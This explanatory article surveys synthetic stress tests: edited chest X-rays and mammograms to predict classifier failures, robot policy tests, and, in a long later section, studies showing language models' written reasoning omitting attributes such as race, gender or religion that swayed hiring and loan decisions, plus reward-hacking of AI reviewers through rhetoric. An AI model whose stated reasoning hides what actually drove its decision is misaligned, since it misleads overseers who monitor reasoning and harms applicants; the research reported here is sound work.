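On the NIH images, the AUC rose by 4 to 14 points out of 100. The abstract gives 3 to 19, which matches the preprint's older figures. On PadChest, most gains were 1 to 3 points, but the AUC rose much more for hernia and fell slightly for lung masses.

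These gains are useful whatever their cause, but they don't show that the model improved because it stopped using shortcuts. The model also had many more training images, and RoentGen was trained on the Boston archive, so the synthetic images could contain information that the NIH collection lacks. A model trained on the same number of synthetic X-rays with shuffled combinations of findings would have been a helpful comparison.

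In a repeat of the stress test, the new model responded much less to unrelated findings. It still overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia when RoentMod added a lung mass, and of an enlarged heart when RoentMod added oedema. Part of the improvement comes from familiarity, though, because the new model had trained on RoentMod's images and could have learned to ignore editing traces that the other models had never seen.

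The retraining also introduced a new error, in which the model tends to underestimate a second disease when a patient has two. Each synthetic X-ray came from a prompt for a single finding, and the model learned to treat one finding as evidence against the others. Cooke and colleagues suggest adding several findings to the same image or recalibrating the model during training.

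## Do synthetic stress tests predict failures on real data?

A lower score on edited X-rays matters to a hospital only if the classifier would also do worse on similar real X-rays. Most medical stress-test studies, including RadEdit, had too few real images to check this.

Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, chose changes for which plenty of real images exist. They trained classifiers on images from one type of scanner, or from patients of one recorded sex. They used generated images to predict how performance would change on the other scanner type or sex, then measured the change on real images.

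### Changing the scanner in three steps

Their generator is a *deep structural causal model*. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved factors particular to the case. Here, the direct causes of an X-ray image are the scanner type and the recorded sex, and the only direct cause of a mammogram is the scanner type. The unobserved factors cover everything else about the patient and the exposure. "Deep" means that a neural network learns the equation for the image.

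The network is a variational autoencoder, like the one Goyal and colleagues used for coloured bars, but with many layers of latent variables. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, introduced this design. It makes a counterfactual in three steps:

1. Infer the latent variables z from the image and its recorded attributes, a.
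2. Replace the scanner type or recorded sex, which turns a into a′.
3. Decode the same z with a′.

The decoder predicts an average value μ and a spread σ for each pixel. The original pixel is x = μ(z, a) + σ(z, a)·ε, where ε captures whatever the decoder failed to predict, and the new image reuses it:

x̃ = μ(z, a′) + σ(z, a′)·ε

Suppose a pixel is 0.60 and the decoder predicts 0.50 with a spread of 0.1, so ε is 1. If the decoder predicts 0.70 for the new scanner with the same spread, the new pixel is 0.80.

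Reusing z and ε should preserve the patient's anatomy, but it may not. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that in the basic version of such a model, several sets of latent values can explain an image equally well. The model could then fit its training images and still treat part of the anatomy as an effect of the scanner.

The same research group had earlier trained this kind of generator on the same two collections and checked whether its edits changed the intended attribute (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024, *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*). The edited images fooled a scanner classifier 94% of the time for X-rays and 77% for mammograms, and changes of sex succeeded 77% of the time. Some X-rays from one of the two scanners have printed text, which the generator adds or removes when it changes the scanner, and this may explain part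 of the 94%.

### Matched patients and ordinary perturbations

Stammel and colleagues trained X-ray classifiers to detect pneumonia in images from PadChest, and mammography classifiers to sort breasts into four density categories in images from EMBED, an American collection. They used three network designs and trained each from three random starting points. The X-ray classifiers were trained on images from Philips or IDC scanners, on images of men or women, or on one combination of scanner and sex. The mammography classifiers were all trained on images from one scanner model and tested on images from three others.

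A different mix of patients can change a score even if the scanner has no effect. The X-ray study used average precision, which for random guessing is about equal to the share of patients with pneumonia, roughly 6% for one scanner and 2% for the other. Stammel and colleagues therefore selected real images from the new group so that each combination of age band and diagnosis was as common as in the classifier's original test set. This left 2,542 IDC images, 153 with pneumonia, and 6,179 Philips images, 121 with pneumonia. For mammograms, they matched the density categories. Each generated set had the same size and mix of labels as its real counterpart.

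For comparison, they also applied five ordinary perturbations to the original test images: changes of gamma (which mostly affects mid-tones), contrast, brightness and sharpness, and a blur. Each had one fixed strength, regardless of the target scanner. For a given mammography classifier, each perturbation therefore predicts the same loss on all three new scanners, however much the real losses differ.

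### How closely did the predictions match?

The table compares predicted and real changes in performance. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of results that the test ordered correctly minus the share it ordered incorrectly.

| Change | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best ordinary perturbation | Right direction, generated images | Kendall's τ, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% | 0.49 |
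| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% | 0.70 |
| Scanner and sex together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% | 0.53 |

The X-ray scanners were a good test of whether a method can predict the direction of a change, because performance fell on Philips images but rose on IDC images. The generated images predicted both changes, while the ordinary perturbations did not predict the improvement. The 96% for mammography is less impressive because performance fell on the real images from the new scanners, so a rule that always predicted a loss would have done about as well.

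The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive given that τ is only 0.49. It pools nine classifiers that moved to IDC images with nine that moved to Philips images, so 81 of the 153 possible pairs compare a classifier from one group with a classifier from the other. The test correctly predicted whether each classifier would improve or get worse, so if all nine improved on IDC and all nine got worse on Philips, it ordered those 81 pairs correctly. In that case, a τ of 0.49 means that it ordered only 33 of the other 72 pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The test predicted which scanner would cause trouble, but apparently not which classifiers would lose the most performance.

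*GraphUniverse* (2025), a benchmark for models that process networks of linked items, has a similar problem. Its main comparison of model rankings on synthetic and real data leaves out two models that consistently do badly, because including them inflates the correlation between the rankings.

The results for recorded sex are better in this respect. By the same arithmetic, a τ of 0.70 means the test correctly ordered at least 49 of the 72 pairs within groups. This is some evidence that the test can help someone choose between classifiers.

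### Why correlation is not calibration

For predicted changes x and real changes y, the correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Subtracting the averages removes any constant error, and dividing by the spread removes any error of scale. Suppose four classifiers really lose 2, 4, 6 and 8 points, and a test predicts losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is a perfect 1, but a hospital that tolerates a loss of 5 points would accept all four classifiers and be wrong about two. Even the direction can be wrong. If the real changes are −3, −2 and −1 and the predictions are +1, +2 and +3, r is again 1.

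A *calibrated* test accurately predicts the size of the change. Stammel and colleagues measured calibration by the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and real changes. The table gives this error for the scanners, in average precision for X-rays and AUC for mammograms.

| New scanner | Generated images | Best ordinary perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| IDC (X-ray) | 0.032 | 0.031 |
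| Philips (X-ray) | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| Senograph 2000D (mammography) | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad Selenia (mammography) | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Clearview CSm (mammography) | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The last column favors the perturbations because it shows only the best of five, chosen after the results were known. The generated images had the smallest error in all six tests that involved recorded sex.

On the Senograph 2000D, tests with generated images missed most of the loss. The perturbations barely affected the classifiers, and their estimates were off by 0.033 to 0.040, so the real loss was probably around 0.04. Incomplete edits may partly explain why the generated images missed so much. If about a quarter of them still looked like images from the old scanner, as in Roschewitz and colleagues' check, the measured loss would be too small.

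Average precision and AUC depend only on how a classifier ranks patients, but a hospital also needs a threshold for calling a case positive. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compared one classifier's results on real and synthetic test sets of 16,761 images each. AUC differed by less than 1%, while measures more sensitive to the threshold, such as F1 and precision, differed by 1.8 to 3.5 points. Choosing the threshold on real validation images roughly halved the gap in F1.

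### What the generator had already seen

Stammel and colleagues trained their generator on images from every scanner in the study, including those that were new to the classifiers. Its training data included no diagnoses and no test patients, but the generator still learned what each scanner's images look like. The method could therefore help a hospital that has many images from a new scanner but few with confirmed diagnoses. It can't predict how a classifier will perform on a scanner that was missing from the generator's training data, or reveal a problem with an attribute that nobody thought to change.

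This also makes the comparison with ordinary perturbations uneven, because nobody adjusted those to resemble the target scanner. A fairer baseline would be a simple brightness and contrast correction fitted to the same unlabelled images.

The causal diagram is also an assumption. It represents scanner type and recorded sex as unrelated and leaves out age and disease. Pneumonia was about three times as common in one scanner's X-rays as in the other's, so the generator could have learned some signs of disease as part of how that scanner's images look. Stammel and colleagues warn that changing the recorded sex may also change anatomy, imaging conditions or shortcut cues associated with sex.

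Many of the 18 to 36 results behind each correlation share a network design, training data and test images. Because the results are not independent, Stammel and colleagues give no p-values. Four of the real test sets contained only 54 to 83 pneumonia cases, and an unusual group of patients in one of these sets would have affected the results of every classifier tested on it.

### Robots, roads and weather

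In robotics, researchers can rebuild an edited scene and run the robot in it, much as Leclerc and colleagues photographed copies of their rendered scenes. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested two *policies*, programs that turn camera images into movements, on a robot arm that picks up objects. The researchers used an image editor to make twelve changes, such as blue lighting, a person nearby or a different table height. They then measured how far each edited image was from familiar ones in the policy's internal representation, and counted distant images as predicted failures, without running the policies on the edited images.

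More than 500 real trials then tested these predictions. The predicted and real rankings of the twelve changes had a correlation of 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. With about 20 trials per change, chance alone could produce an average error of up to about 9 points, so only the second policy's predictions were clearly off. One weakness was the edited lighting, because the editor left the shadows unchanged.

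In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) ran robot policies inside a video model that generates what the robot's cameras would see. They edited the opening scene to change the background, add a small or large toy, or replace the object to be handled, then recreated the scenes with real props. For their best policy, the simulator correctly ranked the four changes by difficulty, and its predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the real ones. That correlation was calculated from only a handful of conditions, and the predicted rates were too low.

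*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025) found that its video model ranked policies correctly but underestimated them on familiar actions and overestimated them on unfamiliar ones. A tester can't correct both errors by shifting every prediction by the same amount, because that would make one of them worse. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the video model.

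A model can also rank the same on real and synthetic images but make different mistakes on each. In Zhi and colleagues' test with road debris, the model Rex-Omni came last on both real and generated drone images, but it produced 1.9 false alarms per real image and 10.2 per generated one.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) compared simple digital effects with photographs of real bad weather, using models that label every pixel of a street scene. The models' scores under digital and real snow had a correlation of 0.867, though the two look quite different to people. The correlation for fog was only 0.349, and digital frost predicted performance in real fog better than digital fog did, at 0.680. How realistic an effect looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it will predict failures. These correlations also compare scores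 rather than changes in scores, so they can be high just because some models are better in all conditions.

Dünkel and colleagues found that generated snow, rain and fog lowered a classifier's accuracy less than photographs of real bad weather did. They suspect that the photographs also differed in image quality and size. Generated weather that was too mild would also produce this gap.

The size of the error can change with the generator. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) tested models on pictures of 100 cultural facts. Llama 3.2 Vision scored 78% with real photographs, 55% with pictures from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 76% with pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Applying a correction based on the older generator to the newer one's results would have greatly overestimated accuracy on real photographs.

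## Which influences on language models' decisions go unmentioned in their reasoning?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. If editing an attribute changes the decision, a tester can then check whether the written reasoning includes that attribute as a reason. An *unverbalized influence* is an attribute that shifts the decision but isn't given as a reason. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning will miss it.

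In an early test of this kind, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) changed prompt features that should have been irrelevant and found that the models' explanations left out features that had influenced their answers. Many later studies add a hint to a question, such as that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and count how often a model that switches its answer mentions the hint. *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the usual rate at around 20% to 40%.

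### Résumés with realistic details

Hints like these are artificial. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on deciding whom to interview, a task companies already give them. They changed the names and pronouns on real résumés to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

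With simple prompts, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta and the models answered only "yes" or "no". Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted all the language about diversity from Meta's description. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They then reached about 12 points averaged over the four instructions,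 and 15 with particular instructions.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés depended on the applicant's name, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. According to the LessWrong post, the team checked more than 1,000 responses from three models and found no such mention. Karvonen and Marks suggest that résumé screening is easy enough for a model to reach a decision without written reasoning, so the reasoning it does write can be a justification after the fact. A harder problem might require the model to write out more of its real reasoning.

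Removing names doesn't necessarily remove the influence. In another test, the researchers left out the names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Open models favoured candidates from two historically Black institutions (Howard and Morehouse) over those from two mostly White ones (Georgetown and Emory).

A college also signals prestige and region, so Karvonen and Marks looked inside the models. They found a direction u in a model's internal activations that separated Black from White people in a different set of invented scenarios. They then moved each activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

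v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

This greatly reduced the effect of the colleges, which is good evidence that the models were inferring race from them.

The prompts were still not fully realistic, because they contained little information about the job. Adding real job requirements might make the gaps smaller or larger.

### Letting a language model propose the attributes

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated both this choice and the rest of the test.

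1. Sort the inputs, such as résumés, into ten groups of similar texts and take three from each group.
2. Give these 30 inputs to a language model, OpenAI's o3, and have it propose attributes that might sway a decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers. For each attribute, it also writes one instruction for adding it and one for removing it.
3. Have a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, follow these instructions to write two versions of each input.
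4. Have GPT-5.2 rate up to 100 pairs per attribute for unrelated changes. Drop the attribute if fewer than 75% of the pairs are acceptable.
5. Run the tested model on original inputs, and drop any attribute that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its responses.
6. Run the tested model on the pairs, starting with about 200 inputs and adding more in stages. Drop any attribute that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.
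7. Apply McNemar's test to the flips for the remaining attributes.

Step 6 covers only flipped decisions because the attribute may have made a difference in those cases. If a model mentions religion only when it doesn't affect the decision, the model's reasoning still omits religion's influence.

### Testing many attributes without being fooled by luck

For Claude Sonnet 4 on loan applications, 84 attributes reached the testing stage. If none of them had any effect, about four would still pass a test at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of attributes:

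0.05/84 ≈ 0.0006

This keeps the chance of even one false finding among the 84 to at most 5%.

Checking the results after every stage creates a similar problem, because each check is another chance for luck to produce a small p-value. The pipeline uses a rule from clinical trials, *O'Brien–Fleming alpha spending*, that sets a much stricter threshold early on:

threshold = 2(1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here t is the share of the inputs used so far, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z (about 3.43 for Claude) is the value that corresponds to the final threshold. Once all the inputs have been used, t is 1 and the threshold is 0.0006. Halfway through, the threshold is only about 0.000001, so the pipeline stops then only if the evidence is very strong.

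The method also stops testing an attribute early if simulations give it less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. The two rules cut costs by roughly a third. The study cost $5,043 in model fees, or about $97 for each influence it found.

### What the pipeline found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. The hiring task used the résumés from Karvonen and Marks, and the other two tasks used synthetic applications. The table shows in how many models each kind of attribute had an unverbalized influence.

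| Task | Inputs | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish ability (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | English proficiency (3), formal tone (2) |
| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

The pipeline reported 52 influences in all, though many are different ways of varying the same attribute, such as changing a first name or only the pronouns. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with a median of 3.1. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minority groups.

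Only six of the 52 involve something other than gender, race, ethnicity or religion, but the pipeline found these six without anyone specifying them in advance. Adding fluent Spanish to a résumé raised QwQ-32B's acceptance rate by 4.0 points, although the job didn't require it. For loan applications, both Gemma models and Gemini favoured flawless English over versions with grammatical errors, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. The Gemma models also favoured formal wording. In one pair, Gemma 3 27B rejected a casually worded request for a holiday loan, calling the holiday a significant red flag, but approved the formal version on the grounds that the applicant's finances outweighed that concern.

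Arcuschin and colleagues tried other languages on 200 résumés to see whether Spanish mattered as a skill or as a sign of ethnicity. The table gives the change in acceptance rate in percentage points.

| Model | Spanish added | French added | German added | Mandarin added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +5.5 |
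| Gemma 3 27B | +4.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 |

French and German didn't help as much as Spanish, which suggests that ethnicity plays a part and that the models don't simply value a second language. But none of these effects passed the full test, and QwQ-32B, the model with the original finding, wasn't included.

An influence can also go unmentioned in the reasoning for one task but appear in the reasoning for another. When the researchers tested English proficiency in hiring, it changed the acceptance rate by 21.5 points and appeared in the reasoning 79% of the time.

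### One sentence about religion

One of the loan applications was from a fictional applicant named Miguel Garcia. The pipeline wrote two versions of it that differed only in a sentence about his religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, calling his debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, stating that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion as a factor in either response.

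This pair is weak evidence by itself. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that running a language model again on the same prompt can also change the output. Arcuschin and colleagues drew one response per version, at a setting that lets responses vary, so some decisions would have flipped without any edit. One version of the application also described Garcia as Hindu, an unusual combination of name and religion that the model may rarely have encountered.

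Across the whole set of applications, Claude approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority religion, or about 37 more per 1,000 applications. If decisions had flipped at random, the flips should have largely cancelled out. The p-value was 0.0000009, far below the corrected threshold. Claude cited religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of the flipped cases, so "unverbalized" here means rarely mentioned rather than never.

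The published 95% confidence interval for this effect is wide, at 0.4 to 7.0 points, and only 35 of the study's 52 intervals exclude zero, which seems to conflict with such strict testing. This is probably because the intervals come from the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two versions as unrelated groups and so loses the precision gained by pairing. A paired interval derived from the p-value is about 2.2 to 5.2 points.

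### How well does the pipeline work?

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the pipeline with positive controls. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour loan applicants with a given attribute, testing 20 attributes in both directions. They told the model to hide the preference in 40 cases and to state it openly in another 40. The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences (85%), always identifying the direction correctly, and correctly filtered out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the language model that checks the reasoning wrongly marked the attribute as cited.

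These controls were easier than the real task in two ways. The secret instructions were to always approve one group and always reject the other, which should produce much larger effects than 2 to 6 points. The attributes also came from the pipeline's own list, so the controls don't test whether o3 would have proposed them.

The test often has too little data to detect smaller effects. With 1,600 pairs, a threshold of 0.001 and flips in 20% of pairs, an effect has to be about 4.6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. In five repeats of the loan test on Gemma 3 12B, the pipeline found an effect of gender every time, English proficiency and formal tone four times, and minority ethnicity only twice, though it never found opposite effects in different runs. Failing to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores an attribute.

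Arcuschin and colleagues call their effect sizes lower bounds because their strict tests suppress borderline findings, but leaving out small effects doesn't make the reported ones too small. When a test has limited power, the estimates that pass tend to be too large, because an estimate that is too high by chance is more likely to cross the threshold.

The check for unrelated changes removed 235 of 556 proposed attributes, or 42%. Among those it rejected was school prestige, because the rewriter often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. It also rejected age, because making a candidate look younger removed years of experience. GPT-5.2's ratings were within one point of a human's on a five-point scale for 80% of 75 pairs, so some flawed pairs probably remained. (Later sections take up how to correct for a rewriter's habits, and attributes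 that nobody proposes.)

Some tests of gender treated the male version as having the attribute, and others the female version. The effect favoured women in both, so it could not have come from a rewriter that always improved the version with the attribute. The tests of formal tone and English proficiency ran in only one direction, so they don't rule out this fault.

### What counts as mentioning a reason?

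In these tests, the models' reasoning mentioned most of the influences on their decisions. On loans, 99 attributes significantly affected QwQ-32B's decisions at some stage, and the pipeline removed 96 of them because the reasoning cited them. QwQ-32B had extra training to reason through problems, but a standard model built on the same base had nearly the same rate, 104 out of 107. Arcuschin and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of artificial hints, in which reasoning models mentioned the hint 59% of the time and other models 7%.

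The pipeline counts dismissing an attribute as mentioning it, so it can remove an attribute from the list even if the model described its influence inaccurately. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds. In admissions, it gave a student's likely ethnicity as a reason, writing that it "adds diversity value". On loans, it called demographic details "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If those details still changed its decisions, its reasoning would be misleading, but the filter could remove the attribute as openly stated.

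The language model's judgements matched those of human readers on 84 of 100 examples. It was more likely to flag a citation where people found none than to miss one, so the filter probably discarded some real unverbalized influences. The exact 30% cutoff matters less, because the reasoning usually cited an attribute either very often or hardly at all.

### From an influence to a judgement about fairness

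Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" only descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions. Whether a shift is unfair depends on the task. Speaking Spanish is a reasonable qualification for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, even if the model's reasoning doesn't mention it, while race would be an unfair basis for a loan even if the reasoning did mention it. A lender can use the pipeline to find out that its model responds to formal wording, but the lender has to decide whether wording is a legitimate factor in a loan decision.

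The direction of an effect needs care too, because it can depend on the inputs. Suppose a model prefers names that fit a stereotype of the occupation. With invented numbers, a woman's name raises the acceptance rate by 10 points on nurses' résumés and lowers it by 10 points on engineers'. If 70% of the résumés come from nurses, the average effect is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4 points,

and the model seems to favour women. If only 30% come from nurses, the same model gives −4 points and seems to favour men. Arcuschin and colleagues used a single job description, for software engineering, so their hiring test can't show whether the effect would reverse for other jobs. They argue that confounding of this kind is unlikely to explain everything, since the direction was the same across three tasks and several companies' models.

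Other studies agree only in part. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found a preference for women, using Japanese résumés and prompts. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model was more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés from Singapore, in which languages and hobbies hinted at the applicant's ethnicity and gender. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. A claim that a model "favours women" therefore needs to specify the decision, the applicants and the setting.

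The preference for women and minorities may have arisen because companies overcorrected when training their models to avoid discrimination. Arcuschin and colleagues raise this possibility but have no direct evidence for it. Comparing a model before and after that training would test it more directly.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

*Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, argues for using the same paired inputs as a training signal. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two small models this way, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted either a single word or a hint about the answer into questions and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that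 had not, and 0 otherwise.

The measure of success was the correlation between whether an inserted word influenced the model's decision and whether the model mentioned it. A model that always or never mentions the inserted word scores zero. If half the insertions have an influence, a model that mentions 75% of those and 25% of the others scores 0.5. After training with inserted words, the score on new questions rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

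Training the models only to answer whether an insertion had changed their decision worked about as well on that question, but they still didn't mention the insertion in their explanations. For hints, however, the paper reports identical scores for the two kinds of training (0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen). An exact match on both models is unlikely, so those figures are less reliable.

The training's effects transferred to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. Llama scored 0.18 on hints after training on inserted words, and Qwen showed no such transfer. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions affected the models' decisions, and they never updated those records. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old records rather than from better disclosure.

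*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) worked with models of up to 235 billion parameters. It rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict how the first would answer altered inputs. This made a monitor 35 percentage points more accurate in tests with inserted cues, but improved predictions on more general changes to the input by only 2 points. Training with cues that pushed the model towards an answer didn't help with cues that pushed it away from one.

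## How can a text rewriter create an effect that is not there?

A language model that adds an attribute to a text often also tidies up the rest. If the model under test gives tidier text a higher score, the tester may wrongly conclude that the attribute raised the score. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided this by discarding every attribute that their rewriter couldn't change cleanly. Another approach is to keep the imperfect rewrites and make the rewriter's unintended changes cancel out.

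### From crowdworkers to prompts

At first, researchers often paid people to write the altered texts. For *CEBaB* (Abraham et al., 2022), crowdworkers rewrote each of 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal, such as the food, service, noise or ambiance, had been different. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts. Five workers checked each edit, and five gave each text an overall star rating, so a tester can compare how much a change in the food affects a model's prediction with how much it affects the human ratings.

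Abraham and colleagues used the collection to evaluate methods that estimate attribute effects without altered texts. Most couldn't beat a simple baseline that finds a different real review with the desired combination of attributes and compares the model's outputs on the two reviews.

Writing altered texts by hand is slow, taking 4 to 5 minutes each according to a figure cited in *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021). Wu and colleagues point out that people also overlook some kinds of change. Asked to alter "It is great for kids", a person may think of "not great" but miss "great for no one". They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 186,451 pairs of related sentences so that a user could request a type of change, such as a negation, and mark where it should go. Crowdworkers judged 76% to 86% of the results, depending on the dataset, likely to be written by native speakers.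 *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some of Polyjuice's sentences still contained the placeholder for a blank.

Newer language models can rewrite a text from an instruction alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to make a single change, such as making a text longer or more positive, and to leave everything else the same. It cost them roughly $60 to rewrite about 25,000 film reviews twice each.

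### "Change nothing else"

GPT-4o didn't follow the second half of that instruction reliably. When it shortened film reviews, it also removed stray HTML tags. It corrected typos, improved the formatting and made the tone slightly more formal. It sometimes answered questions instead of rewriting them. More recently, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that language models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked to make only grammar edits.

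One warning sign is a score that rises whichever way the attribute changes. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) had language models rewrite scientific papers and AI reviewers score them. Among papers with low original ratings, rewriting the claims about scope in one direction raised the average presentation score by 0.22 points, and rewriting them in the opposite direction raised it by 0.28. The rewriting itself may have raised the scores. Some of the rise could also be luck, since papers selected for low ratings tend to score higher when rated again. Comparing the two rewrites removes both problems and leaves a difference of only about 0.05 points.

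### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues designed their method, RATE, for *reward models*. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models, so a reward model that favours long answers can produce a language model that writes rambling answers.

Let R(y) be the score of a response y. The rewriter changes the attribute to its opposite value, giving y′, and then changes it back, giving y″. The obvious method compares the original with the first rewrite. RATE compares the two rewrites. In each case, the effect is the score with the attribute minus the score without it:

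| Original response | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | R(y) − R(y′) | R(y″) − R(y′) |
| Lacks the attribute | R(y′) − R(y) | R(y′) − R(y″) |

The averages over the two rows estimate the effect among responses that have the attribute and among those that lack it. Averaging these two estimates, weighted by the number of responses in each row, gives the overall attribute effect.

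In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. The original review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some" and corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the word "It" but not the typos, and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which would mean that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

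Like DeGrave and colleagues, who compared two generated skin pictures, RATE compares two generated versions, but it makes them one after the other. Making both directly from the original would be awkward here, because asking for a longer version of an already long answer would test a different change.

A single rewrite can still give the correct average effect. Suppose the attribute adds τ to the score and the rewriter's tidying adds p. The single-rewrite estimate is τ − p for responses that had the attribute and τ + p for those that lacked it, so the tidying cancels in the overall average if the two groups are the same size. It doesn't cancel if one group has more to tidy. For example, suppose that starting with a vowel has no effect on a review's score, but only reviews that start with a vowel contain typos, and correcting them adds 2 points. The estimates are then −2 for those reviews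 and 0 for the others, and their average is −1, although the true effect is 0.

### The two assumptions

RATE divides the other features of a response into those that the rewriter leaves alone, z, such as the topic, and those that it may change, ξ, such as spelling and tone. The first assumption is that the rewriter draws ξ from the same distribution every time, regardless of the original text and the direction of the rewrite. The second is that these features contribute separately to the score:

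R = g(w, z) + h(ξ),

where w is 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and g and h may also depend on the prompt. Under the first assumption, h(ξ) has the same average for both rewrites. It therefore drops out of the difference, leaving g(1, z) − g(0, z), which is the effect of the attribute. The effect can still vary with the topic, because g depends on both w and z.

The first assumption fails if the rewriter makes an unwanted change in one direction only. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues' rewriter often lowered the level of a degree along with the prestige of the college. If raising the prestige again also restores the degree, both comparisons mix the effect of prestige with the effect of degree level. In general, if rewriting towards the attribute adds d₁ to the score through other changes and rewriting away from it adds d₀, the double-rewrite estimate is τ + d₁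 − d₀, and more data doesn't remove the error d₁ − d₀.

It also fails if the text keeps changing with each rewrite. If the second rewrite scores δ higher than the first because of further tidying, the estimate is τ + δ for responses that started with the attribute and τ − δ for those that started without it. These errors cancel only if the two groups are equally large and drift by the same amount. A tester could check for drift by rewriting a third time, since the third version should score about the same as the first if there is no drift.

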